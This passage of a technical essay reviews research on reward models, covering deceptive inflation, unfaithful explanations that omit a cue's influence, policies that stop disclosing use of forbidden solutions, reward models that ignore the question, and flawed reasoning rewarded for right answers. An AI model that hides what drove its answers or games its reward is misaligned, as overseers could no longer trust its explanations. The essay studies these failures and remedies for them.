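Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side grows. The right side can grow only if overestimates increase, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates shrink at the cost of true value, which is overjustification. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.)

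When a correct output is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the evaluator either approves or rejects, $\bar E^{+}$ is the share of outputs that are wrong but approved, and $\bar E^{-}$ is the share that are right but rejected. The evaluators in the programming task approved many more wrong outputs and about the same share of right ones, so the change looks like deceptive inflation. However, the theorem predicts only the direction of such effects, not their size.

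It also depends on the evaluator not knowing how the policy behaves. An ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would judge it correctly on average, even without observing anything. In the example, someone who knew that the agent hides every error would treat an empty log as a failure, so hiding errors would no longer raise its score. A reward model trained once reflects what its labellers believed at the time, while the policy keeps changing. Fresh labels on the new policy's responses might therefore help, but only if the labellers can find out what has changed.

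Lang and colleagues consider another remedy, in which developers model what the evaluator believes and work backwards to the true values. In the example, a developer who knows that the evaluator sees a 20% chance of a hidden failure still can't recover the true values from the inferred value of −1.2 alone, because it gives one equation with two unknowns, the value of doing nothing and the value of a hidden failure. Other comparisons can sometimes supply the missing equations, but in some cases no amount of feedback determines the true values, and the remaining ambiguity can be large enough for a policy to do arbitrarily badly.

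### Explanations that hide what drove the answer

The missing evidence can also be about how the policy reached its answer, since a reward model is given only the written text. Researchers call an explanation unfaithful if it leaves out the real reason for an answer. Such an explanation can still be a valid argument, but a policy that omits a bad reason often has to produce a made-up one that is better.

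Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B". They kept the cases in which the cue changed a model's answer, usually from right to wrong. In some explanations, the model acknowledged the cue's influence. In one example, it judged the Mississippian culture to be the best answer but chose the Hohokam out of respect for the professor's opinion. Another explanation didn't mention the professor and falsely stated that the Hohokam fitted the description.

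The researchers had no access to the reward models that companies use, so they asked GPT-4o to rate each explanation from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions. They compared faithful and unfaithful explanations that gave the same answer to the same question. A reward for correct answers alone would give both the same score, but GPT-4o usually rated the unfaithful one higher.

How often it did so is less clear. The main text reports rates from 63% for a Gemini model's explanations to 71% for a Qwen model's, but the appendix breaks the results down by cue and reports 65–86% for Gemini and 84–100% for Qwen. An overall rate must fall between the lowest and highest rates of its parts, so the two sets of figures can't come from the same calculation on the same data. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Every figure is above 50%, but the samples were small, and the 65% for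 one Gemini comparison in the appendix has a margin of error of 20 points.

Other factors may also explain GPT-4o's preference. Two of the four cues came with an instruction not to let them influence the answer, so a faithful explanation had to reveal that the instruction was broken. But the preference was also strong for the professor cue, which had no such instruction. Length is harder to rule out, because the shorter explanation was the unfaithful one in 69% to 82% of pairs, depending on the model. A judge that merely penalized long and hesitant explanations would have produced similar results. Rating pairs of equal length would help separate the effect of length from that of faithfulness.

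In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) ran a similar test with two real reward models from Skywork, built on Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. In their maths task, the prompt included a "math book" with the problem's solution, along with an instruction not to use the solutions. In a second task, a policy chose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about someone's job, with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

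Without the instruction, the Gemma-based reward model gave high scores to correct maths answers that used the book, whether or not they disclosed it. With the instruction, it penalised answers that disclosed using the book but still gave high scores to those that didn't. Penalising a disclosed violation is reasonable, but the reward model couldn't detect undisclosed ones, so the easiest way for a policy to keep its reward was to stop mentioning the book.

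The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, behaved this way before further training. Its accuracy was 18.1 points higher when the book contained the solution than when it contained an unrelated one, but the share of explanations that mentioned using the solutions was only 1.6 points higher.

In the maths task, best-of-16 selection with the Gemma-based reward model raised accuracy from 74.7% to 93.3%, while the share of explanations admitting use of the book fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. But the advantage of having the solution in the prompt narrowed slightly, from 17.0 to 15.1 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from selecting better maths, which the reward model could detect without information about the book. In the pronoun task, however, selection increased reliance on stereotypes: the effect of showing the job rather than a neutral word grew from 7.9 to 23.1 points.

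Ferreira and colleagues then gave the reward model the missing information. They ran each prompt again without the forbidden material. If the answer was correct (or stereotypical) only when that material was present, they added a sentence to the response stating that the policy had used it. The reward model scored the response with this sentence included, and the researchers trained the policy to prefer its highest-scoring responses to its lowest-scoring ones. The table shows how often the trained policy relied on the forbidden material without disclosing it, as judged by a majority of 16 samples.

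| Reward model used in training | Maths | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama-based, ordinary input | 35.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama-based, with admissions added | 29.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-based, ordinary input | 39.0% | 26.0% |
| Gemma-based, with admissions added | 34.3% | 15.2% |

Adding the admissions reduced hidden reliance in all four of these comparisons, though in maths it stayed above its level before training. Ferreira and colleagues also tried a cruder rule that added the admission whenever the answer changed, and measured the policy's single most likely response as well as the majority. Across all variations, hidden reliance fell in 14 of 16 comparisons, and both exceptions were in maths with the Gemma-based reward model.

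This is cleaner evidence on missing information than the reading task, because the researchers changed what the reward model knew and left the policy's prompt alone. But the measure is somewhat circular, since the rule for adding admissions is almost the same as the rule for counting hidden reliance. A more independent measure is how much the policy's answers depend on the forbidden material. Adding the admissions reduced this dependence by an average of 4.7 points in maths and 6 in the pronoun task, compared with ordinary training.

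A single rerun can also mislead. The policy may change its answer by chance, or it may have copied a solution it could have worked out anyway, in which case the rerun gives the same answer and the copying goes unnoticed. Developers also need to know in advance which part of the prompt to remove. In both tasks they knew this because they had put the forbidden material there themselves.

The maths results are weak evidence of whether reward models prefer unsound arguments, because a policy that copied the answer may still have written a valid derivation of it. Chua and Evans's Hohokam example is more relevant, since the unfaithful explanation there rests on a false claim about history. A reward model with enough knowledge could reject that claim without any information about the policy. But it can identify an invented quotation from an unfamiliar story only if it has the story's text and uses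 it. Researchers can test whether it uses the text by deleting parts of its input.

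## Scores after the question or the steps are removed

Xu and colleagues ran deletion tests on four reward models that score maths solutions. Two are process reward models from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two, an outcome model and a process model, build on Llama 3.1 8B. All four learned from labels of correctness, so the results may not carry over to preference-trained models. For each problem, the researchers sampled several solutions from a language model, scored them, and scored them again after one of six changes:

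| Change | What the reward model received |
|---|---|
| Question deleted | The solution alone |
| Question swapped | The solution and another problem's question |
| Numbers altered | The solution and its question, with random numbers in the question |
| First half cut | The question and the second half of the steps |
| Last half cut | The question and the first half of the steps |
| Only the answer kept | The question and the final answer |

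They conclude that reward models' scores depend mostly on whether a solution is internally consistent, and only a little on the question. The results support this more strongly on some of their three measures than on others.

### Score changes, rankings and selection

The simplest measure is the absolute change in score, $|r-r^*|$, where $r$ is the original score and $r^*$ is the score after the input is edited. With the smaller Skywork model, deleting the question generally changed scores less than cutting steps did, and keeping only the final answer changed them most. Altering the question's numbers shifted scores more than replacing the whole question did, especially on GSM8K.

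An absolute change in score doesn't show whether a flawed solution's score rose or fell. Suppose deleting the question moves a correct solution's score from 0.9 to 0.7 and a flawed one's from 0.5 to 0.7. Both scores change by 0.2, and the two solutions now score the same. If both scores had fallen by 0.2, the absolute changes would be identical, but the correct solution would still score 0.4 higher.

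A large change in score can also be the right response. Changing the numbers in a question usually makes a correct solution wrong, so its score should fall sharply. The large effect of altered numbers is therefore evidence that the model does compare the solution with the question.

Rank correlation measures whether the solutions to a problem stay in the same order. Xu and colleagues use Spearman's coefficient,

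$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places that solution $i$ moved among $N$ solutions. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. Deleting the question preserved the order better than the other changes did. But $\rho$ treats all places alike. In a ranking of four, exchanging the top two solutions gives 0.8 and so does exchanging the bottom two, although only the first exchange affects which solution best-of-4 returns.

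Best-of-N accuracy is more useful because it accounts for correctness. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and three harder sets (MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math). A 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model wrote the solutions for the Skywork scorers, with N = 16, and a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote them for the Llama-based scorers, with N = 8.

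| Input to the reward model | Skywork process, 1.5B | Skywork process, 7B | Llama outcome, 8B | Llama process, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Full input | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question deleted | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half cut | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half cut | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question swapped | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

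(Two averages in the paper for the larger Skywork model don't match the four results behind them. The table has the recalculated figures, 65.5 instead of 64.5 for the last half cut and 64.5 instead of 64.7 for the swapped question.)

For the smaller Skywork model, deleting the question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. But selection had added only 2.1 points, partly because the Qwen policy already solved most GSM8K and MATH500 problems. Differences this small could easily be noise. With N = 8, the same reward model picked a correct MATH500 solution 84.6% of the time from the full input and 87.0% of the time when the last half of every solution was removed.

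The Llama-based scorers had more room to improve results. Selection with the outcome model added 10.4 points, and deleting the question removed 3.0 points (about 29%) of that gain. The Llama process model lost about 24% of its gain. Both models kept most of their benefit without the question, but these losses seem too large to fit Xu and colleagues' description of the effect as minor.

Scorers can retain much of their performance without the question for innocent reasons. A worked solution usually repeats the quantities in the question, so a scorer can often reconstruct the question from it. The policy had also read the question, so many of its mistakes were probably slips in algebra or arithmetic, which a scorer can find in the solution itself. If the policy had misread the question in half of its solutions, deleting the question would presumably have reduced performance much more.

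When the questions are swapped, even a perfect scorer would lose its whole gain, because none of the solutions would answer the new question. It would rate them all as wrong and have no basis for choosing between them. The fall to 24.0%, slightly below the accuracy without selection, therefore doesn't show that the scorer relies on consistency instead of understanding, although Xu and colleagues treat it as further evidence of this. Three of the four models lost all or nearly all of their gain, so they were clearly using the question when they had one. The smaller Skywork model kept about half of its gain, so it seems to have continued ranking solutions by their internal quality.

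Removing steps tests how a reward model scores incomplete reasoning rather than false reasoning. The Llama outcome model kept about 75% of its gain when the last half of each solution, including the final answer, was removed. Its score therefore doesn't depend only on recognising a plausible answer. The model may have checked the early steps or learned how successful solutions tend to begin.

### A coherent solution to the wrong problem

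Selection results don't show how high the scores are. A scorer that gave 0.9 to every solution to the wrong question would select as badly as one that gave them all 0.1, but only the first would reward a policy for answering the wrong question. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) report changes in score and whether they were increases or decreases. They tested the larger Skywork model and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a newer process reward model, on solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark where people marked where the reasoning goes wrong.

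In one example, Jeff's work is 3 miles away and he walks there and back 5 times a week. The solution calculates 6 miles a day and 30 miles a week. The researchers then changed the question to 8 miles and 7 times a week but left the solution alone. The right answer is now 112, but the solution's arithmetic is still correct, so a reader can tell that its premises are false only by checking them against the question.

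The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded, lengthened, shortened or reordered | −0.01 to −0.03 | −0.02 to −0.04 |
| Question deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question swapped | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question altered | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unsupported assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that such models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. The results with altered numbers are strong evidence against this as a general description of the Qwen model. The solutions remained exactly as fluent after the numbers were altered, but their scores fell almost to the bottom of the scale.

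The results for swapped questions fit the conclusion better. Scores can't fall below 0, so an average drop of 0.85 means that the original scores averaged at least 0.85. If the researchers used much the same solutions throughout, those solutions still averaged at least 0.53 when paired with an unrelated question. A coherent solution to the wrong problem can therefore score well with this model. Oddly, a complete mismatch lowered scores less than a few wrong numbers did. Qwen's model learned to find the first wrong step, so perhaps it treats a number that contradicts the question as an error in a particular step but can't link an unrelated question to any one step.

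The paper gives conflicting results for Skywork. According to its text, the model reliably penalises swapped questions, with most changes near −0.8, but the appendix gives an average of −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the selection results from Xu and colleagues, swapping the question removed nearly all of Skywork's gain, while deleting it removed very little. This slightly favours the text, because the appendix gives the same average drop for swapping and deleting.

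The two sets of results also show why score changes alone can be misleading. Deleting the question lowered the Skywork model's average score by 0.20 but reduced its gain from selection by less than a tenth, so the scores of right and wrong solutions must have fallen by roughly the same amount.

The last row of the table needs careful interpretation. Tiwari and colleagues take a solution's score from its lowest-scoring step for Qwen and from its final step for Skywork, so one bad step in the middle affects Qwen's score more directly. Some of the added assumptions may also be harmless. One example inserts "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20", which is unjustified but doesn't necessarily change the calculation that follows. The averages also combine solutions that were originally right with those that were originally wrong, so they can't show which kind benefits more when a scorer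 doesn't take the question into account.

The training data probably causes this weakness. If nearly every solution in the data answers the question it is paired with, a scorer can predict the labels well by looking for errors inside the solution, without checking it against the question. Xu and colleagues propose adding counterfactual tasks to the training. A simple version would change the numbers in a question, as in Jeff's case, keep the solution that was correct for the original, and label it wrong.

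### Swapped prompts in preference-trained models

Preference training can have the same weakness. Suppose one response explains how to boil an egg and another explains how to fry one. Which is better depends on what the user asked. But if the pair appears in the data only with a prompt about boiling, a reward model can fit the label by learning that the boiling response is better whatever the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that the Bradley-Terry loss falls just as well when the model ignores the prompt in this way.

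They also found signs of it in a public reward model for general chat, QRM-Llama3-8B. When they replaced each prompt with others from the dataset, the difference between the two responses' scores stayed centred on its original value. The pairs came from the model's training data, so some of this may be memorisation. Some may also be legitimate, because a response with a false claim or a garbled sentence is worse under almost any prompt.

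To separate the two parts, Mao and colleagues define the prompt-free gap between responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ as the number $\Delta_2$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\Delta_2\big)\big]=\tfrac12$$

where the average runs over the prompts that could have produced the pair. If the first response leads by 3 under one prompt and by 1 under another equally likely one, the prompt-free gap is 2. What remains is +1 and −1, the part that depends on the prompt. Their training method postpones pairs with a large prompt-free gap, and the resulting reward models beat strong baselines on standard tests. The method might also postpone pairs in which one response contains an obvious factual error, since that error produces a prompt-free gap too.

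Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine the constant shared by all responses to a prompt, but in practice that constant isn't arbitrary. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models, three of them trained on preference pairs, to select the top 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. They then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score, which they estimated from separate responses. The order within each prompt stayed the same, but the average human rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The prompt averages therefore carried some information about quality, though this information could have come from the responses alone, since they reveal a lot about what the user asked.

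### Formatting features in a process reward model

If a scorer underuses the question, it may be relying on the reasoning in the solution or only on how the solution looks. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to find out which. They first used it to guide seven language models. At each step, the language model wrote five possible continuations and the system kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of four standard maths models and three problem sets. For three reasoning models, which write long exploratory chains of thought, accuracy fell in eight of nine combinations. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B on OlympiadBench, which improved from 24% to 41.5%, although the paper's text says that guidance gave reasoning models no benefit.

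To explain the failures, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the reward model. These networks represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features from a large set, here 60 out of 32,768. At layer 15 of 28, the researchers found 50 features that were much more active on text from reasoning models than on text from standard ones. Ten responded to mathematical expressions, terms or ways of discussing a problem. The other 40 responded to what the paper calls formatting artefacts, such as whitespace, punctuation and special characters.

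The 80% is a share of the features that distinguish two styles of writing, not the share of the score that depends on formatting. Reasoning models format their text differently, so a search for differences was likely to find formatting. Dontsov and colleagues did not switch off any of the features to see whether scores changed. The classification is also debatable, since the formatting group includes features that respond to Greek letters and mathematical symbols.

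In an analysis more directly about scores, they fitted linear regressions that predict a step's score from the reward model's internal state at each layer. For steps from reasoning models, the state at the second layer explained more than 60% of the variation in scores. For steps from standard models, the early layers explained almost none. The reward model has done little processing by the second layer, so simple cues in the wording or layout probably account for much of the 60%. Those cues could still be informative. For example, a step that begins with "Wait" may be more likely to follow a mistake.

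*SteerRM* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four other models, where most formatting-related features were in layers 0 to 3. This shows where formatting information appears, but not that the score depends on it. A direct test would give reasoning models' solutions the same layout as standard models' solutions, without changing the words, and check whether the Qwen scorer became better at choosing between them.

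## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Some of a scorer's shortcuts may start in its labels, especially when those labels record only whether the final answer is right. Suppose a bag holds 64 marbles, 16 of them red, and the question is what percentage are red. Here are two invented solutions:

- The fraction is 16/64. Cancel the 6 on top with the 6 below, which leaves 1/4. A quarter is 25%.
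- The fraction is 16/64. Divide top and bottom by 16, which leaves 1/4. A quarter is 0.25, so the answer is 2.5%.

The first solution cancels digits, a trick that would also wrongly turn 13/34 into 1/4. The second divides by 16 and is sound until it converts 0.25 to a percentage. Grading against an answer key nevertheless labels the first solution 1 and the second 0. Training an outcome reward model on these labels therefore treats cancelling digits as good work and dividing by 16 as bad work. If a developer trains on the two solutions as a pair, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the digit-cancelling solution's score above the other's.

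When an answer is easy to check, many developers now skip the reward model and reward the policy directly for matching the answer key, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most of the recent evidence comes from this setting. It shows how often an answer's correctness fails to match the soundness of the reasoning behind it, but it is only indirect evidence of how a reward model trained on answer labels would score that reasoning.

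### Outcome models that track the steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, compared training on answer labels with training on step labels, using GSM8K. They measured accuracy and the share of right-answer solutions that contained a reasoning error. Training on answers alone produced about as many right answers with much less labelling, but it left more errors in the reasoning. Their best systems had a reasoning error rate of 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier result, and this required either step labels or a learned reward model that approximated them.

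Uesato and colleagues found that an outcome reward model could approximate step-level feedback. Its scores agreed more closely with the step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. They suspected that a network can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the final answer. If so, the approximation may be less reliable on harder problems, where a bad step may be difficult to recognise.

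More recent counts help to show how answer labels can teach a model about steps. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, took 1,000 solutions to maths problems from a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, running without its extended thinking mode. A language model then judged each step. These are the counts for the 997 solutions in their breakdown:

| Solution | Solutions | Right steps | Wrong steps |
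|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all steps right | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
| Right answer, some steps wrong | 194 | 566 | 350 |
| Wrong answer, all steps right | 18 | 101 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, some steps wrong | 591 | 1,521 | 1,630 |

A reward based on the final answer would reinforce wrong steps, which made up 18.2% of the steps in right-answer solutions. It would also discourage right steps, which made up 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions.

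The labels are noisy, but they are better than those percentages suggest. In the same counts, 49% of right steps were in solutions with a right answer, compared with 18% of wrong steps. If an outcome model learned from these solutions, the average label would be 0.49 for a right step and 0.18 for a wrong one. A network that could tell right steps from wrong ones would therefore lower its loss by scoring wrong steps lower, even though nobody had labelled individual steps.

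However, the average label hides the most harmful flaws. A step that usually ruins the answer gets a low average label, but a bad habit that rarely affects the answer gets a high one, so training gives an outcome model little signal that the habit is wrong.

The 49.9% also overstates how much sound reasoning the labels penalize. The judge was told to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so a step that correctly uses a wrong number counts as right. Only 18 of the 609 wrong-answer solutions had no step that the judge marked wrong. A complete derivation with no errors should give the right answer, so in these 18 the judge may have missed an error, or the policy may have stopped before finishing. Xie and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with the judge's verdicts on steps.

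### What the flaws look like

A wrong step can be anything from a harmless slip to an invented derivation. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on answer labels alone, and four annotators helped to classify the flaws in its right-answer solutions. They found six kinds:

| Flaw | Example | Count |
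|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by $x$ without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralising from cases | Testing $n=1,2,3$ and declaring a rule for all $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct $x=1003$ after a confused passage | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
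| Errors that don't affect the outcome | Finding $x=-5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x\rvert$ | 15 |

How serious some of these errors are depends largely on how strict the grader is. Many teachers would accept a solution that forgot to rule out $x=0$, and a final answer of $\lvert x\rvert = 5$ is some evidence that the rest of the work was competent. A miracle step is more serious because the written argument does nothing to establish the answer.

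The policy may produce miracle steps because it already has access to the answer. Mang and colleagues told the model to give a final answer with no working and collected its 64 most likely responses. These included the right answer for 83% of problems where the model had produced miracle steps and 63% of problems where its reasoning had other flaws. They think memorised answers probably contribute. But the comparison doesn't establish memorisation as the cause, because 64 attempts give the model many chances to guess correctly, and the two groups of problems may differ in how easy their answers are to estimate.

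Larger models also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which every right answer from their 4-billion-parameter model had flawed reasoning, and gave them to four larger models. They found these flawed positives in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The researchers chose questions that invite flawed solutions, so these rates are a poor guide to how the models do on ordinary questions. All four models date from 2025.

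### Paying less for a flawed right answer

The simplest remedy still checks answers against a key but reduces the reward when the reasoning is flawed. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, first used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge right-answer solutions from three language models, and it found flaws in 20–40% of them. During ordinary reinforcement learning on answers, a policy's accuracy rose while the flawed share of its right answers stayed at around 30%, as one would expect from a reward that treats flawed and sound solutions alike.

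The remedy needs a detector that is fast enough to run during training. Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the first wrong step in solutions that reach the right answer. The detector receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. When it correctly labels a solution flawed, it loses a fraction of a point that grows with the distance between the step it named and the real error. Without this penalty, it could receive full reward for guessing "flawed" without locating the error. On a benchmark of solutions with right answers, 87.5% of those it flagged were flawed, and it flagged 91.4% of the flawed ones.

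The policy then earns 1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a right answer with flawed reasoning (a flawed positive), and −1 for a wrong answer. Training compares each solution with the average for the same problem, so it discourages flawed positives only when sound solutions outnumber wrong ones. Suppose a policy writes one sound solution, two flawed positives and five wrong solutions. The average reward is −0.5, so the flawed positives are above average and training makes them more likely. If the policy later writes five sound solutions, two flawed positives and one wrong solution, the average is +0.5 and training makes the flawed positives less likely.

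Ding and colleagues want this switch because they found that flawed positives help a weak policy improve quickly at first. The table compares a 32-billion-parameter policy trained on answers alone with one trained with the penalty. AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, and GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Measure | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
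|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 38.9% → 42.4% | 29.5% → 33.5% | 51.0% → 53.1% |
| Flawed share of right answers, model's judgement | 15.5% → 7.1% | 10.9% → 1.7% | 45.7% → 42.0% |
| Flawed among 20 right answers, human judgement | 4 → 2 | 1 → 0 | 10 → 7 |

The 32-billion-parameter judge also labelled the detector's training data, so some of the improvement in the second row may come from the policy adapting to that judge's labelling criteria. The human checks also found an improvement, though each covered only 20 solutions.

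A more detailed reward worked less well. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the policy for the proportion of steps before the first detected error, it learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the others, which left gaps in the reasoning. The penalty also does not help the marble solution that ended in 2.5%, because every wrong answer still earns −1.

### Rewarding the work as well as the answer

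Rubrics can give credit for sound reasoning regardless of the final answer. In Mang and colleagues' method, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a marking scheme for each problem, with criteria aimed at the six kinds of flaw. A 4-billion-parameter reward model then uses the problem and scheme to score each solution from 0 to 10. This score replaces the answer check during training.

The main measure is the share of problems on which at least one of many attempts reaches the right answer by reasoning that Gemini accepts. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the share was 26.7% for the policy trained on answers and 62.6% for the one trained on rubrics. When any right answer counted, whatever the reasoning, the shares were 57.9% and 83.9%. So Gemini accepted at least one solution for about 46% of the problems that the first policy answered correctly at least once, and for about 75% of those that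 the second did.

With so many attempts, the judge also has many chances to accept a flawed solution by mistake, so both verified figures are probably too high. Another concern is that Gemini wrote the marking schemes, scored the reward model's training examples and judged the results. Mang and colleagues found that its verdicts agreed closely with those of human experts and did not favor the rubric-trained policy.

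Rubric training changed the kinds of flaws as well as their number. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that didn't affect the outcome rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute the rise to fuller derivations, which leave more room for small mistakes. This seems like an improvement overall, but a measure that counts every flaw equally would understate it.

A score for the whole solution still gives good and bad steps the same reward. Xie and colleagues therefore attach each rubric item to a step. GPT-5 compares right and wrong solutions to a problem and lists the steps that deserve credit, the common errors, and any clever but optional ideas. During training, a smaller language model identifies which items apply to a new solution and at which steps. The method adds up the credit for each step, normalises it against the credit for the same-numbered step in other solutions,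 and adds the result to the reward for the answer.

Suppose half of the solutions to a problem are right, so a right answer adds 1 to the signal for each of its steps and a wrong answer subtracts 1. If a step in a wrong solution gets a rubric adjustment of +1.3, its total is +0.3, and training makes that step more likely. A bad step in a right solution can end up negative in the same way. Comparing steps that have the same number in different solutions is rather crude, though, because step 3 may be algebra in one solution and a final check in another.

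Xie and colleagues compared this method with one that used the same rubrics but gave each solution a single score. With this method, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 72.5% rather than 69.0% for an 8-billion-parameter policy, and 75.8% rather than 73.1% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Since the rubrics were the same, the gain probably comes from assigning credit to steps.

There is less direct evidence that the reasoning became sounder. On AIME 2025, solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 10 of 29 to 14 of 30. Right answers with a wrong step fell from two to none, but the policy had also produced none before any of this training, when it got four answers right. In a larger sample, the single score had encouraged the policy to keep correcting itself. Under that score, 48.1% of 960 responses contained repetitive loops, compared with 26.5% when steps were rewarded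 separately.

### Why another study found almost none

By contrast, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model they tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. They argue that maths problems have so many possible answers that a policy is unlikely to reach the right one without valid reasoning.

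The easier answers are to guess, the larger the share of right answers that come from guessing. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 60% of questions, gets all of those right, and guesses on the rest. With two options, half the guesses are right, so guesses make up 25% of right answers. With four options the share is 14%, and if only one guess in a hundred is right, it is 0.7%. This fits the results of Ding and colleagues, who found far more right answers with flawed reasoning on multiple-choice questions than in maths competitions.

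A large answer space protects against lucky guesses but much less against gaps in an argument, and few of the six kinds of flaw are guesses. Someone who forgets to check that $x$ isn't zero, or who generalizes from three cases, will often get the right answer however many possible answers there are. A recalled answer is also right more often than a random guess.

Part of the disagreement comes from how hard the problems were for the models involved. Xie's 8-billion-parameter model solved only 39% of the 1,000 sampled problems but solves about 87% of MATH-500. Ding and colleagues found that flawed positives were most common on problems a model seldom solved, so a study of a capable model on MATH-500 should find fewer of them.

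The error rate also depends on whether one counts steps or solutions. In Xie's data, 18.2% of the steps in 388 right-answer solutions were wrong, but 50% of those solutions contained a wrong step. Each solution has about five steps, so errors in a minority of steps can affect half of the solutions. Wang and colleagues counted solutions, so the 50% is the right comparison, which makes the disagreement larger.

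The remaining difference is how strictly the judges graded. Xie's judge had to fail a step for any error. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each solution with a reference solution and assess whether the process was valid. Under that standard, a solution could easily pass despite a missing check or a harmless slip. Judges can also be too harsh. Ding and colleagues found that many models flagged trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions. On their benchmark, one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model flagged about 41% more solutions than were actually flawed.

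Mang and colleagues provide the closest comparison, because they also used MATH-500 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found a substantial gap between right answers and verified solutions on all four of their benchmarks. Their policy was small and trained only on answers, and their instructions told Gemini which flaws to look for. Grading one set of solutions under both sets of instructions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definition of a flaw. Until then, "extremely rare" is best read as a claim about seriously invalid solutions to fairly easy problems.

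### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Guessing is a much bigger problem for reward models that write out a judgement. A generative reward model that compares two responses has only two possible verdicts, and developers often train it by rewarding the correct one. It can then earn full reward for a bad critique that ends in the correct verdict, much as a policy can for a bad proof that ends in the correct answer.

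In one example from Wang and colleagues, a reward model compared two responses explaining the causes of the French Revolution. It judged both factually correct and chose the first for its clearer structure. The human annotator also chose the first, but because the second contained historical errors. Because the reward model missed those errors, the same reasoning could have produced the wrong verdict if the inaccurate response had been better structured.

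Wang and colleagues measured how common this is using HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which annotators explained their choices. A language model extracted the main points from the human and reward model critiques and measured how much they overlapped. Among correct verdicts, the model's critique was flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

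These rates depend on treating the annotator's reasons as the standard, so a critique could identify a real fault that the annotator didn't mention and still count as flawed. The researchers checked the measure against their own labels for 49 critiques, and the best version based on main points agreed with those labels 92% of the time. That supports the measure, but the sample is small.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) measures "rationale consistency", or how well a model's reasons match human reasons. It reports that this measure distinguishes between models with similar accuracy, and that training on verdicts alone lowers rationale consistency. Rewarding both the verdict and the reasons reversed the decline.

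Wang and colleagues use a similar remedy. A wrong verdict earns nothing, and a correct one earns 1, plus a bonus if its critique sufficiently resembles the human critique. Most preference datasets contain no written critiques, so a second model learns from HelpSteer3 to predict the bonus and supplies it for datasets without critiques. The researchers keep updating this second model during training because its predictions get worse as the reward model's critiques change.

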